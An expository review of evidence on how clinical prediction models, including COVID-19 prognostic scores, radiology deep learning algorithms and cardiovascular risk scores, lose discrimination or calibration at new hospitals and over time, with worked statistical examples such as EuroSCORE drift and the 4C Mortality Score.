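*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a living systematic review, updated as studies appeared. In early April 2020 it covered 66 models. The final update, with studies up to 17 February 2021, covers 731 models and validations. It concentrates on the 606 prognostic ones because widespread testing had made diagnostic models less useful. Of the 606, 381 are new models and 225 are external tests of existing ones.

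The reviewers rated each of these with PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI. A high risk of bias means that the model will probably do worse in practice than its study reports. They rated 545 of the 606 (90%) at high risk, 32 as unclear and 29 at low risk. The 29 were seven new models and 22 external tests. The rating depends more on how the study was done than on how well the model predicts. For example, the 4C Mortality Score did better than its rivals in later tests but is not among the seven new models rated at low risk.

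The most common fault, in 67% of cases, was too small a sample. The median new model came from 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome. In 56% of cases the researchers measured performance incompletely or with unsuitable statistics, in 48% they mishandled missing data, and in 41% they did not properly allow for overfitting. Only 26% of studies showed a calibration plot. An extreme case in the first update of the review is a model of severe disease in 105 Chinese children, eight of whom were severely ill. Its developers reported a perfect F1 score on the same children they had used to train it.

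Many early studies also biased their samples by leaving out patients who had neither died nor recovered when data collection ended. Suppose a hospital has admitted 200 patients, of whom 30 have died, 70 have gone home and 100 are still on the wards, where 10 more will die. The true death rate is 40 in 200, or 20%, but a study that drops the 100 unresolved patients finds 30 in 100, or 30%. A model trained on those data will overestimate risk. Its average prediction will still look right if the developers test it on a random fifth of the 100 resolved patients, because about 30% of the test patients died too.

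Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found worse problems in models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Their preprint covers studies from January to early October 2020. They excluded 258 of the 319 papers they judged relevant because the methods were not documented well enough to reproduce. They found that none of the models in the remaining 61 papers was of potential clinical use. They rated 54 of these papers at high risk of bias in at least one area and the other seven at unclear risk in at least one.

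Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 images came from adults. A network can separate the two groups by telling children's chests from adults'. This is a more extreme version of the shortcut that DeGrave and colleagues found when positive and negative images came from different sources. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model detected COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68 from images with the lungs removed.

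Of the 61 papers, 47 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of these used a public collection that already contained the training images. The overlap was easy to miss because researchers had repeatedly merged public collections and released them under new names.

### Twenty-two models against age and oxygen saturation

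All 22 external tests that Wynants and colleagues rated at low risk of bias come from a single study. In *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) rebuilt 22 published models and ran them on 411 consecutive adults admitted with COVID-19 to University College Hospital in London between February and April 2020. Of these patients, 115 (28%) died and 180 (44%) deteriorated, meaning they died or needed breathing support beyond standard oxygen. Seventeen of the models were specific to COVID-19, and ten of those were developed from Chinese data. The other five were older scores, such as NEWS2, which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse.

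The researchers also tested five single measurements they had picked in advance. The table compares the best of these with some of the models. A negative calibration-in-the-large (here on the log-odds scale) means predicted risks were too high.

| Predictor | Outcome | AUROC (95% interval) | Calibration slope | Calibration-in-the-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carr "final" model (UK) | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 (0.74–0.82) | 1.04 | 0.33 |
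| NEWS2 | Deterioration within 24 hours | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | – | – |
| Oxygen saturation alone | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | – | – |
| Huang model (China) | Deterioration in hospital | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | 0.18 | −4.26 |
| Xie model (China) | Death in hospital | 0.76 (0.69–0.82) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Age alone | Death in hospital | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | – | – |
| Hu model (China) | Death in hospital | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) | 0.33 | −1.07 |
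| Yan model (China) | Death | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) | – | – |

No model for predicting death had a higher AUROC than the patient's age alone. A model developed on simulated data reached 0.71, well above the Yan model, which was developed on data from real patients and used three blood tests.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the models by net benefit, which is the share of all patients whom the model correctly flags, minus the share it wrongly flags multiplied by the odds at the treatment threshold. A doctor who treats at a risk of 20% accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct one. If 28% of patients die, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.28 − 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.10. A useful model must have a higher net benefit than both treating everyone and using a rule based on age.

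None of the 22 models consistently beat the best single measurement across the range of thresholds. The researchers had first recalibrated every model to the London patients, so poor calibration cannot explain this result. The models did not rank patients much better than age or oxygen saturation did.

The test has weaknesses. It covers one hospital, and with 411 patients the intervals are too wide to separate an AUROC of 0.76 from one of 0.78. Laboratories had measured lactate dehydrogenase, which the Huang, Xie and Yan models need, in only 45% of patients, so the researchers estimated the missing values statistically. (Results were similar when they used only patients with complete data.)

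The Huang model's calibration also looks worse than it should because the external test used a different outcome. The model was built to predict "severe" COVID-19, which patients could meet with an oxygen saturation of 93% or less. The median saturation on arrival in London was 91%, so more than half of the patients met that criterion on admission. Gupta and colleagues counted only breathing support or death, which explains some of the model's large overestimate. Audits of sepsis models have had the same problem.

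### Ranking and calibration in 18 countries

Measuring how much a model's performance varies from place to place requires data from several hospitals, not just one in London. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) collected individual records of nearly 47,000 patients admitted to hospital in 18 countries between November 2019 and April 2021. They tested eight models separately in each hospital, cohort or country and pooled the results. Death rates ranged from 4% at a Brazilian hospital to 47% at Tongji Hospital in China.

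The table lists the four models that ranked patients best. The prediction interval is the range in which the result at a new site would probably fall. The last two columns show the ratio of observed to predicted deaths and the calibration slope.

| Model | AUROC in its own development data | Pooled AUROC (95% prediction interval) | Observed/predicted deaths | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
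| 4C Mortality Score | 0.79 | 0.80 (0.72–0.86) | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| Wang clinical model | 0.88 | 0.77 (0.63–0.87) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Xie model | 0.89 | 0.75 (0.58–0.86) | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Hu model | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.41–0.92) | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The three models with the highest AUROCs at development lost 11 to 16 points in external testing, while the 4C score's AUROC did not fall. External testing reversed the ranking of the four models, so a reader in 2020 who chose the one with the highest published AUROC would have picked the worst.

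The average prediction is a weak check on a model because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Across all sites, the Xie model predicted about the right number of deaths, but its calibration slope of 0.45 means that its predictions were too extreme. They were too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

For the 4C score, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths had a prediction interval of 0.21 to 2.39, so the number of deaths at a new site could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth of the predicted number to more than double it. None of the eight models was well calibrated in every country, and de Jong and colleagues recommend updating even the best ones locally before use.

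Comparisons between the models need some care because no data set contained every input. The researchers could test the 4C score at only six sites, against 24 for the Wang clinical model, which needs only age and a history of hypertension and heart disease. An analysis that allowed for differences between countries still ranked the 4C score first. The Wang model scored 0.77 with only three inputs, which is further evidence that age accounts for much of the models' predictive performance.

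### The 4C Mortality Score in later waves

Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) developed the 4C Mortality Score in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, using data on patients from 260 British hospitals during the first wave. The score adds points for age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, level of consciousness and two blood tests. An online calculator converts the total into a risk of death.

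The 4C Mortality Score's performance barely changed in the UK's second wave. Knight, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*, tested it on 76,588 new patients and found an AUROC of 0.78, a calibration slope of 1.09 and a calibration-in-the-large of 0.12. Correcting for the calibration-in-the-large would raise a predicted risk of 30% to about 33%. They concluded that the score did not need recalibration. This is a little surprising, because by then there was evidence that steroids prevented deaths in severe disease, and their use should have made the score's predictions too high. Other changes, such as more dangerous variants or more crowded wards, may have raised the risk again.

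The 4C Mortality Score also kept its ranking ability elsewhere. *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* reports AUROCs of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.76 in Ontario's first three waves, and the score predicted better than age alone in each. *External Validation of the 4C Mortality Score and the qSOFA* reports preliminary results from 34 German hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.81 for patients from November 2020 to March 2022, a period that includes the Omicron variant.

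The predicted risks transferred less well. *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* reports how many of 527 patients at a Swiss hospital died in each of the mortality score's four risk bands. Multiplying the number of patients in each band by the original British death rate for that band gives the number of deaths the score would have predicted.

| Points | Swiss patients | Original death rate | Swiss death rate | Deaths expected at the original rate | Actual deaths |
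|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 65 | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4–8 | 199 | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.7 | 4 |
| 9–14 | 254 | 31.4% | 17.7% | 79.8 | 45 |
| 15 or more | 9 | 61.5% | 66.7% | 5.5 | 6 |

The score predicted about 106 deaths, but 55 patients died. The overall death rate was 10.4%, compared with 32.2% in the original British data. The Swiss patients were younger and had fewer other illnesses, and their lower scores account for a fall from 32% to about 20%. The remaining fall from 20% to 10% reflects lower death rates among Swiss patients than among British patients with similar scores. Case mix may explain some of this difference, if Swiss patients tended to be near the bottom of each score band, but probably not all of it.

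New treatments, vaccines and variants can cause this kind of error by changing the risk for patients with the same inputs. Machine learning researchers call this change concept shift. If a drug halved the odds of death for every patient, the true risk for patients scoring 9 to 14 points would fall from 31% to about 19%, but the AUROC would stay the same. For this reason, Wynants and colleagues expect changes in variants and immunity to affect calibration first.

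Vaccination is more complicated than a drug given after admission because it can affect how ill patients are when they arrive. If vaccinated patients survive more often because they arrive less ill, their better oxygen saturation and breathing rate already lower their scores, and the predictions may stay accurate. If they are more likely to survive than unvaccinated patients who arrive in the same condition, the score will overestimate their risk of death. Wynants and colleagues suggest that models using measures of severity might cope better with such changes, but note that this is untested.

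There is little direct evidence on vaccinated patients. De Vito, Colpani and colleagues (2023) report in *Is the 4C Score Still a Valid Item to Predict In-Hospital Mortality* that 13.5% of 1,186 patients at an Italian hospital died between January and July 2022, when Omicron was dominant. That is less than half the death rate among the original British patients, but without the Italian patients' scores it does not show whether the predictions were too high. *ANCOC Score to Predict Mortality in Different SARS-CoV-2 Variants and Vaccination Status* notes that researchers have tested few scores with Omicron and vaccination in mind. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality*, a Colombian study, calls the 4C score's performance stable but recommends checking it on recent patients, because most of its own patients were unvaccinated and fell ill before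 Omicron spread.

Vaccination cannot explain all of the overestimates outside the UK. The patients in the 18-country study were in hospital by April 2021, mostly before vaccines were widely available, and the score already predicted too many deaths on average. It could also overestimate deaths at hospitals that admit milder cases or have more staff and beds per patient.

### Which failures a test at the original hospital would catch

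A model can fail at a new hospital because it never worked properly where it was developed. Overfitting is the simplest case, and bootstrapping or a test on held-out patients should reveal it. Roberts and colleagues rated a sample as large enough only if it had at least 20 patients with the outcome for each variable, though they doubted that this rule suits neural networks. The new models in the review by Wynants and colleagues had a median of 74 such patients, enough for three variables by that standard. The Hu model's calibration slope was 0.33 in London and 0.32 on average across many sites. Such a low slope in both tests suggests a fault in the model itself rather than something peculiar to London.

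Biased sampling is harder to detect, because bootstrapping and random splits reuse the same unrepresentative patients. The Hu model's development data excluded anyone who stayed in hospital for less than seven days. Doctors need the prediction on the day of admission, when they don't yet know how long a patient will stay. A test on every new patient admitted to the same hospital would have included the short stays.

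Correcting the Xie model for overfitting lowered its AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.88, and its developers' external test gave 0.98, but its pooled AUROC across 18 countries was 0.75. The overfitting that bootstrapping detects therefore explains little of the loss. Unrepresentative patients and a real change in conditions could each explain the rest, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish them. The 0.98 also illustrates the risk of relying on small external tests. The median external test in the review had 299 patients, of whom 42 had the outcome, and with 42 patients Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 19 percentage points for sensitivity.

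Most of these failures are consistent with the theory of statistical certificates. The samples were so small that a valid certificate would have been too loose to be useful. Where the sample was also biased, the certificate would have covered a population that no hospital admits, such as patients whose illness had ended by a certain date. Testing the models on new patients at the original hospital would have exposed both problems.

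The 4C score was developed on a large sample from 260 hospitals, and tens of thousands of new British patients confirmed its ranking and predicted risks. A statistical guarantee based on those patients would have been tight and correct for British hospitals in that period. Data from more such patients would not have revealed that the score would predict about twice as many deaths as occurred at the Swiss hospital. van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* that such models needed updating for new places and periods, which requires outcomes from patients in those places and periods.

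## Systematic reviews of how much performance falls at new sites

Researchers audited the Epic sepsis model because hundreds of hospitals used it, and teams built the COVID-19 models in a hurry during an emergency. Neither case shows how much performance a typical model loses at a new hospital. Systematic reviews come closer because they collect all the external tests in a field that meet set criteria, whatever the results. However, they can include only tests that someone ran and published.

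### Radiology algorithms

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that had tested a total of 86 deep learning algorithms on external images. Performance was lower on the external images for 70 algorithms (81%), by at least 0.05 for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). The median loss was therefore just under 0.05 in AUROC. According to Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, another 46.5% of the algorithms changed by less than 0.05 in either direction, and four (4.6%) improved by at least 0.05.

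The external test sets were significantly smaller than the development sets, so chance must have moved many of the individual scores. But chance alone would produce about as many large gains as large losses, and there were 42 large losses and four large gains. Selection may explain part of the imbalance, because developers tend to publish the version with the best internal score. That score is usually partly due to luck, so some of the loss would appear even in new patients from the same hospital.

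Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the loss. Neither the size of the development data set nor the number of institutions that supplied it had a significant effect, they write in a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. This is only weak evidence against training on data from several hospitals, because the 86 algorithms covered many diseases and body parts, and those differences could easily hide a moderate benefit.

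Reviews that pool accuracy across studies are less informative about the loss. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a 2022 meta-analysis, gives an AUROC of 0.93 for 15 studies with internal tests and 0.90 for eight with external tests. In *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 meta-analysis of algorithms that detect macular degeneration in retinal photographs, sensitivity was 91% in studies with external validation and 90% in those without. Both comparisons are largely between different algorithms, so they can't show how much any one algorithm lost. Few studies test the same algorithm both internally and externally. Of the 13 studies of three-dimensional mammography in *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, only one reported both an internal and an external cohort.

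### Cardiovascular models

The largest body of evidence concerns heart disease and stroke. A group at Tufts Medical Center keeps a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular prediction models published from 1990 to early 2015. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, screened more than 54,000 citations of these models and found 2,030 external validations. The median AUROC fell from 0.77 at development to 0.73 at validation.

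Wessler and colleagues also measured each loss as a share of the model's advantage over chance. A fall from 0.77 to 0.73, for example, removes 4 of the 27 points above 0.5, or 15%. The median was a loss of 11%, and the middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 32% to a gain of 3%.

They state that 81% of the validations had a lower AUROC than at development, the same percentage that Yu and colleagues found in radiology. Their figure is probably too high because it appears to count 538 validations that had no development AUROC. Of the 1,147 validations with both AUROCs, 795 (69%) had a lower AUROC than at development and 352 (31%) had an equal or higher one. This split also fits the published quartiles. The upper quartile is a gain, which is possible only if at least a quarter of the validations did better than at development.

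Results for a single model varied widely. The table shows six of the ten most often validated models.

| Score | Predicts | External tests | AUROC at development | Median external AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive EuroSCORE | Death after heart surgery | 86 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.90 |
| GRACE | Death after a heart attack or unstable angina | 53 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.60–0.95 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | Stroke in people with atrial fibrillation | 45 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.45–0.93 |
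| CHADS2 | Stroke in people with atrial fibrillation | 37 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.87 |
| ICH score | Death after a brain haemorrhage | 27 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.94 |
| ACEF | Death after heart surgery | 26 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.54–0.87 |

The two stroke scores were 21 points apart at development but only one point apart in external tests, with the order reversed. The ACEF score, which uses only age, a kidney test and a measure of the heart's pumping, kept its AUROC on average, but its results across 26 tests ranged from close to chance to very good. A hospital that read only one of those tests could have misjudged the score.

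Much of the variation depended on how similar the new patients were to the original ones. Clinicians graded how closely related each pair of populations was, based on care setting, entry criteria, treatment, era and length of follow-up. The median loss in performance was 3.7% for closely related populations, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. Only 7% of the validations used a closely related population.

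A literature review depends on what other teams chose to report, so the Tufts group also ran its own tests. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) tested 104 models from the registry on patient records from publicly available clinical trials, in 158 model-trial pairings. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, a much larger loss than in the literature.

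Clinical trials admit a narrower range of patients than hospitals do, which lowers AUROC even for a model whose predicted risks are all correct. Gulati and colleagues calculated the AUROC each model would have had in the trial if its predictions had been exactly right, and the median was 0.68. They conclude that about half of the loss came from the narrower case mix and half from errors in the models. Subtracting the medians would attribute more to case mix, 0.08 of the 0.12 drop, but the medians come from partly different sets of pairings. Van Calster and colleagues, citing the same study, put the share due to case mix at one third. They seem to have attributed the gap between 0.64 and 0.68 to case mix, whereas Gulati and colleagues define that gap as the models' own error. For models of heart attack and unstable angina, case mix explained nearly all of the loss: the median AUROC was 0.70,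 and the best achievable was 0.71.

The predicted risks were much too extreme, with a median calibration slope of 0.64, and case mix cannot explain this. Gulati and colleagues then compared the models' net benefit with that of treating everyone or treating no one. When the treatment threshold equalled the average risk in the trial, only 8% of the models did worse than the better of those two policies. At half the average risk, 55% did worse, and at twice the average risk, 44% did.

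### Early warning of kidney injury

Doctors usually diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in blood creatinine, which can take 24 to 48 hours to appear. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies, published since 2021, of models that try to predict the injury that far ahead. Seven of the studies reported an AUROC both for the development data and for other hospitals or later patients.

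| Patients | Internal AUROC | AUROC in other hospitals or later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in intensive care (China, US, Netherlands) | 0.86 | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| Adults in intensive care (Taiwan) | 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Adult inpatients (China, several hospitals) | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Adult inpatients (China, one hospital for development) | 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Children in hospital (China) | 0.85 | 0.87 |
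| Adults in intensive care (US) | 0.88 | 0.82 and 0.84 |
| Adults in intensive care (China and US) | 0.72 | 0.58 and 0.80 |

Five of the seven models did no better in any external test than in internal testing. The model for children gained two points, though its external cohort was small. The model in the last row lost 14 points in eICU, an American collection of intensive care records, and gained 8 at a Chinese hospital, so whether it appeared to succeed or fail would have depended on which of the two its developers tried first.

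Bakhit and colleagues rated only two studies at high risk of bias, and these had the two highest internal AUROCs in the review, 0.99 and 0.94. The model that scored 0.99 has not been tested externally. The review used the best model from each study, so its figures are probably optimistic. One of the 13 studies independently tested Epic's kidney injury model and found an AUROC of 0.76, below Epic's estimates. Pooled tests of several other Epic tools also found lower AUROCs than Epic had estimated.

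### Predicting who will respond to treatment

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used machine learning to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs in several independent clinical trials. The models were highly accurate in the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in the others. Pooling several trials for training did not improve predictions for the trial left out.

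*Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) describes an early version of this work, which used five trials with 1,511 patients in total and 125 measurements from the start of treatment, including symptom scales, blood tests and vital signs. The outcome was whether a patient's symptom score had fallen by at least 25% after four weeks. Testing a model across these trials is in some ways easier than testing it at a new hospital, because all five trials recorded the same measurements.

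Each trial had only about 300 patients, or fewer than three for each measurement. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, suggest that the poor results might come from including too many predictors rather than from differences between trials. Testing a model on held-out patients from the same trial would reveal overfitting but not differences between trials. The pooled models failed too, but that does not settle the question, because pooling adds patients but also mixes any differences between trials into the training data.

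Other models of the same kind have held up better. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models of antipsychotic response trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia or on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. Their balanced accuracy for remission (the average of sensitivity and specificity, with 50% as chance) was 62% to 69% within each group and 64% to 66% in the other group. Their internal accuracy was modest, so it had little room to fall. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* had a stronger result with 6,452 patients at three Dutch organisations. Models trained at each organisation with commonly available data had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.80, both on its own patients and at the other two. All three organisations provided basic mental health care in the same country,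 and such similarity was also associated with small losses in the cardiovascular review.

### How often anyone runs an external test

In the Tufts registry, 807 of the 1,382 models (58%) had no external validation by 2017, and a few well-known scores accounted for a large share of the validations. No one had published an external check of calibration for 86% of the models.

Newer methods have not clearly made external validation more common. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction* (Liu, Arena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 machine learning models that predict heart attacks, strokes and related events, published between January 2020 and March 2026. Only 18 (18%) had an external validation, and 59 (58%) had no adequate check of calibration. When a publication described several models, the reviewers chose the one with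 the most rigorous test, so the externally validated share of all published models may be lower. Models with a high AUROC were no more likely than others to have these checks.

Some years ago, a South Korean team found that 6% of the radiology AI studies it reviewed had used external data, according to AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*. The 86 algorithms that Yu and colleagues examined therefore came from a minority of unusually careful studies.

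### What biases the averages

In the Tufts registry, the externally validated models came from larger studies than the others, with a median of 198 patients who had the outcome, compared with 144. Small development samples encourage overfitting, so the untested models would probably lose more performance at new sites. Publication bias may add to this selection. Yu and colleagues list it as a possible limitation, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that journals that demand an external validation may encourage researchers to report only a favourable one.

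Models also perform better when their developers validate them than when independent teams do. In the review by Wessler and colleagues, models kept 9.8 percentage points more of their advantage over chance in validations published in the article that introduced them than in validations by unconnected authors. For a model with an AUROC of 0.77, that is a difference of about 0.026. The gap may have honest causes, such as developers choosing patients more similar to those used to build the model or applying the model more faithfully. After adjustment for the similarity of the patients and other factors, the difference shrank to 5.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

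Small samples mainly widen the spread of results. The median cardiovascular validation had 861 patients, 68 of them with the outcome, whereas Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. If the true AUROC is 0.73, a test of the median size will usually give a result between 0.66 and 0.80. A model with no real loss would appear to lose 0.05 or more in about one such test in 12. The extreme results in the table of cardiovascular scores therefore exaggerate the real differences between hospitals.

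The AUROC reported at development can also be too high. If developers did not correct it for overfitting, part of the published drop in AUROC would have appeared even in new patients at the original hospital.

External patients can also be easier or harder to classify than the original ones. The largest gain in the radiology review came from testing an algorithm on a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. Shortcuts in the external images can raise a score too, so Yu and colleagues caution against treating a high external score as proof that an algorithm generalises. The trial patients in Gulati and colleagues' study were harder to rank because they were so alike. Both Tufts studies drew their models from the same registry, but the median external AUROC was 0.73 in the published validations and 0.64 in the trials.

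## Long-term follow-up of calibration and discrimination

Most of the external tests in the systematic reviews used patients from another hospital and from later years, so they mix the effects of place and time. Researchers can isolate the effect of time by following one unchanged model at the same hospitals year after year. In most of the long series published, the AUROC holds steady while the predicted risks move further from the observed ones, which statisticians call calibration drift.

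### Kidney-injury models in US veterans' hospitals

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals in 2003 to build seven models that predict kidney injury that begins in hospital. The methods included logistic regression, neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees. The team then tested every model on admissions from each of the next nine years.

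All seven models kept their ranking ability, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 up to 2012, but they increasingly overestimated risk. Van Calster and colleagues note that the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have predicted about 24% too many cases by the end. Patients also became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. These changes would normally make kidney injury more common, so the fall probably came from something the models did not measure, such as safer care.

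The regression models drifted most, with overestimates that grew over the years, while those of the random forest and the neural network stayed small and stable. Those two methods also gave accurate risk estimates for a larger share of admissions. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimates to the falling incidence of kidney injury, and the differences between methods to changes in how strongly individual predictors were associated with it.

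Evidence that machine learning models resist drift is mixed. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) followed models built on 2006 admissions until 2013. Davis (2017) reported in the thesis *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* that a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as a random forest when predicting death. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a readmission study in which logistic regression did better, keeping a calibration slope near 1 in later patients while random forests and gradient-boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

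### EuroSCORE in British and Irish heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers built it in 1999 from 14,781 patients at 128 centres in eight European countries and added a logistic version in 2003 (*Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*). Hickey, Grant and colleagues followed the logistic version through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011 and concluded that it no longer suited contemporary surgery (*Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, 2012).

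| Patients | Year | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths | Predicted/observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | Start of study | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| All ages | End of study | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |
| Aged 70–79 | 2002 | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.5 |
| Aged 70–79 | 2016 | 10.6% | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| Aged 80 and over | 2002 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 1.6 |
| Aged 80 and over | 2016 | 15.0% | 4.4% | 3.4 |

The score already overestimated risk in 2001, and by 2011 it predicted nearly three deaths for each one that occurred. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over those years, with no systematic decline.

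The average predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating on older patients and more people with a recent heart attack. Hickey and colleagues suggest that surgeons may have become more willing to take such patients as anaesthesia and aftercare improved. If the risk at each score had stayed the same, mortality would have risen roughly in proportion, from 4.1% to about 5.6%. Instead, it fell to 2.8%, so a patient with a given score was about half as likely to die as at the start. The clearest evidence comes from the oldest patients, whose average score hardly changed while their death rate halved.

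With about 30,000 operations a year, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true gap between average predicted and actual risk in the first year was at most about 2.9 percentage points. By the last year the gap was 4.8 points, which the first-year bound could not have predicted.

The weights of individual risk factors also changed unevenly. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, let the weights vary over time. The weight for an urgent operation stayed fairly stable, while poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the fixed model assigned them. Applying the same correction to every patient would therefore have removed most of the error, but not all.

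EuroSCORE II, developed on data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries, replaced the original EuroSCORE. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* compares the two versions on 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2.4% died. The median predicted risk was 10.7% with the old logistic version and 1.6% with EuroSCORE II. The study concludes that EuroSCORE II underestimates mortality, but the medians don't establish this. The mean predicted risk should match the death rate, and a few patients with very high risks pull the mean above the median. The old version clearly overestimated mortality, since its mean was probably even higher than 10.7%.

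### Why the ranking survives

Bayes' rule splits a patient's odds of having the outcome into two factors:

odds given the patient's data = (π / (1 − π)) × likelihood ratio.

Here π is the prevalence. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the patient's data are among people with the outcome than among people without it. A pure prevalence shift changes π but not the likelihood ratios, so the correction is

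new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

If prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, the multiplier for the odds is (5/95) / (10/90) = 0.474. A predicted risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, which become 0.118, or a risk of 10.6%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 32%. Small risks nearly halve, and larger ones shrink proportionally less.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it does not change their ranking or the AUROC. The shift in prevalence does not change the AUROC either, because the AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, regardless of how many there are of each.

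Better treatment that lowers every patient's odds of death by the same factor has almost the same effect as a prevalence shift, as long as deaths are rare. EuroSCORE's history is closer to the better-treatment case. In a pure prevalence shift, the average score would have fallen slightly because fewer patients would have resembled those who die. By the end of the British and Irish series, the predicted odds had to be multiplied by about 0.35 to match the death rate, which turns a predicted risk of 10% into about 4%.

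### More recent series

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed models for three conditions at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. For each condition at each hospital, they trained a separate neural network on earlier years and tested it on later ones. Most of the team work for Dedalus, the company that developed the models.

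| Hospital and condition | Years | Patients with the condition | Patients with an alert | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nürtingen, kidney injury | 2018 → 2021 | 14.6% → 17.6% | 22.4% → 26.6% | 0.905 → 0.907 |
| Nürtingen, delirium | 2018 → 2021 | 2.2% → 2.6% | 10.8% → 15.4% | 0.976 → 0.962 |
| Nürtingen, sepsis | 2018 → 2021 | 1.7% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 17.2% | 0.963 → 0.956 |
| Bad Oeynhausen, kidney injury | 2019 → 2021 | 25.2% → 25.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% | 0.908 → 0.914 |
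| Bad Oeynhausen, delirium | 2019 → 2021 | 3.3% → 2.9% | 20.6% → 20.5% | 0.947 → 0.936 |
| Bad Oeynhausen, sepsis | 2019 → 2021 | 3.7% → 3.9% | 12.8% → 12.8% | 0.974 → 0.984 |

No AUROC changed significantly between years. These AUROCs are weak evidence of early warning ability, because the researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record already contains most of the signs of the illness. The Epic sepsis model also appeared to perform much better when auditors included every score until discharge.

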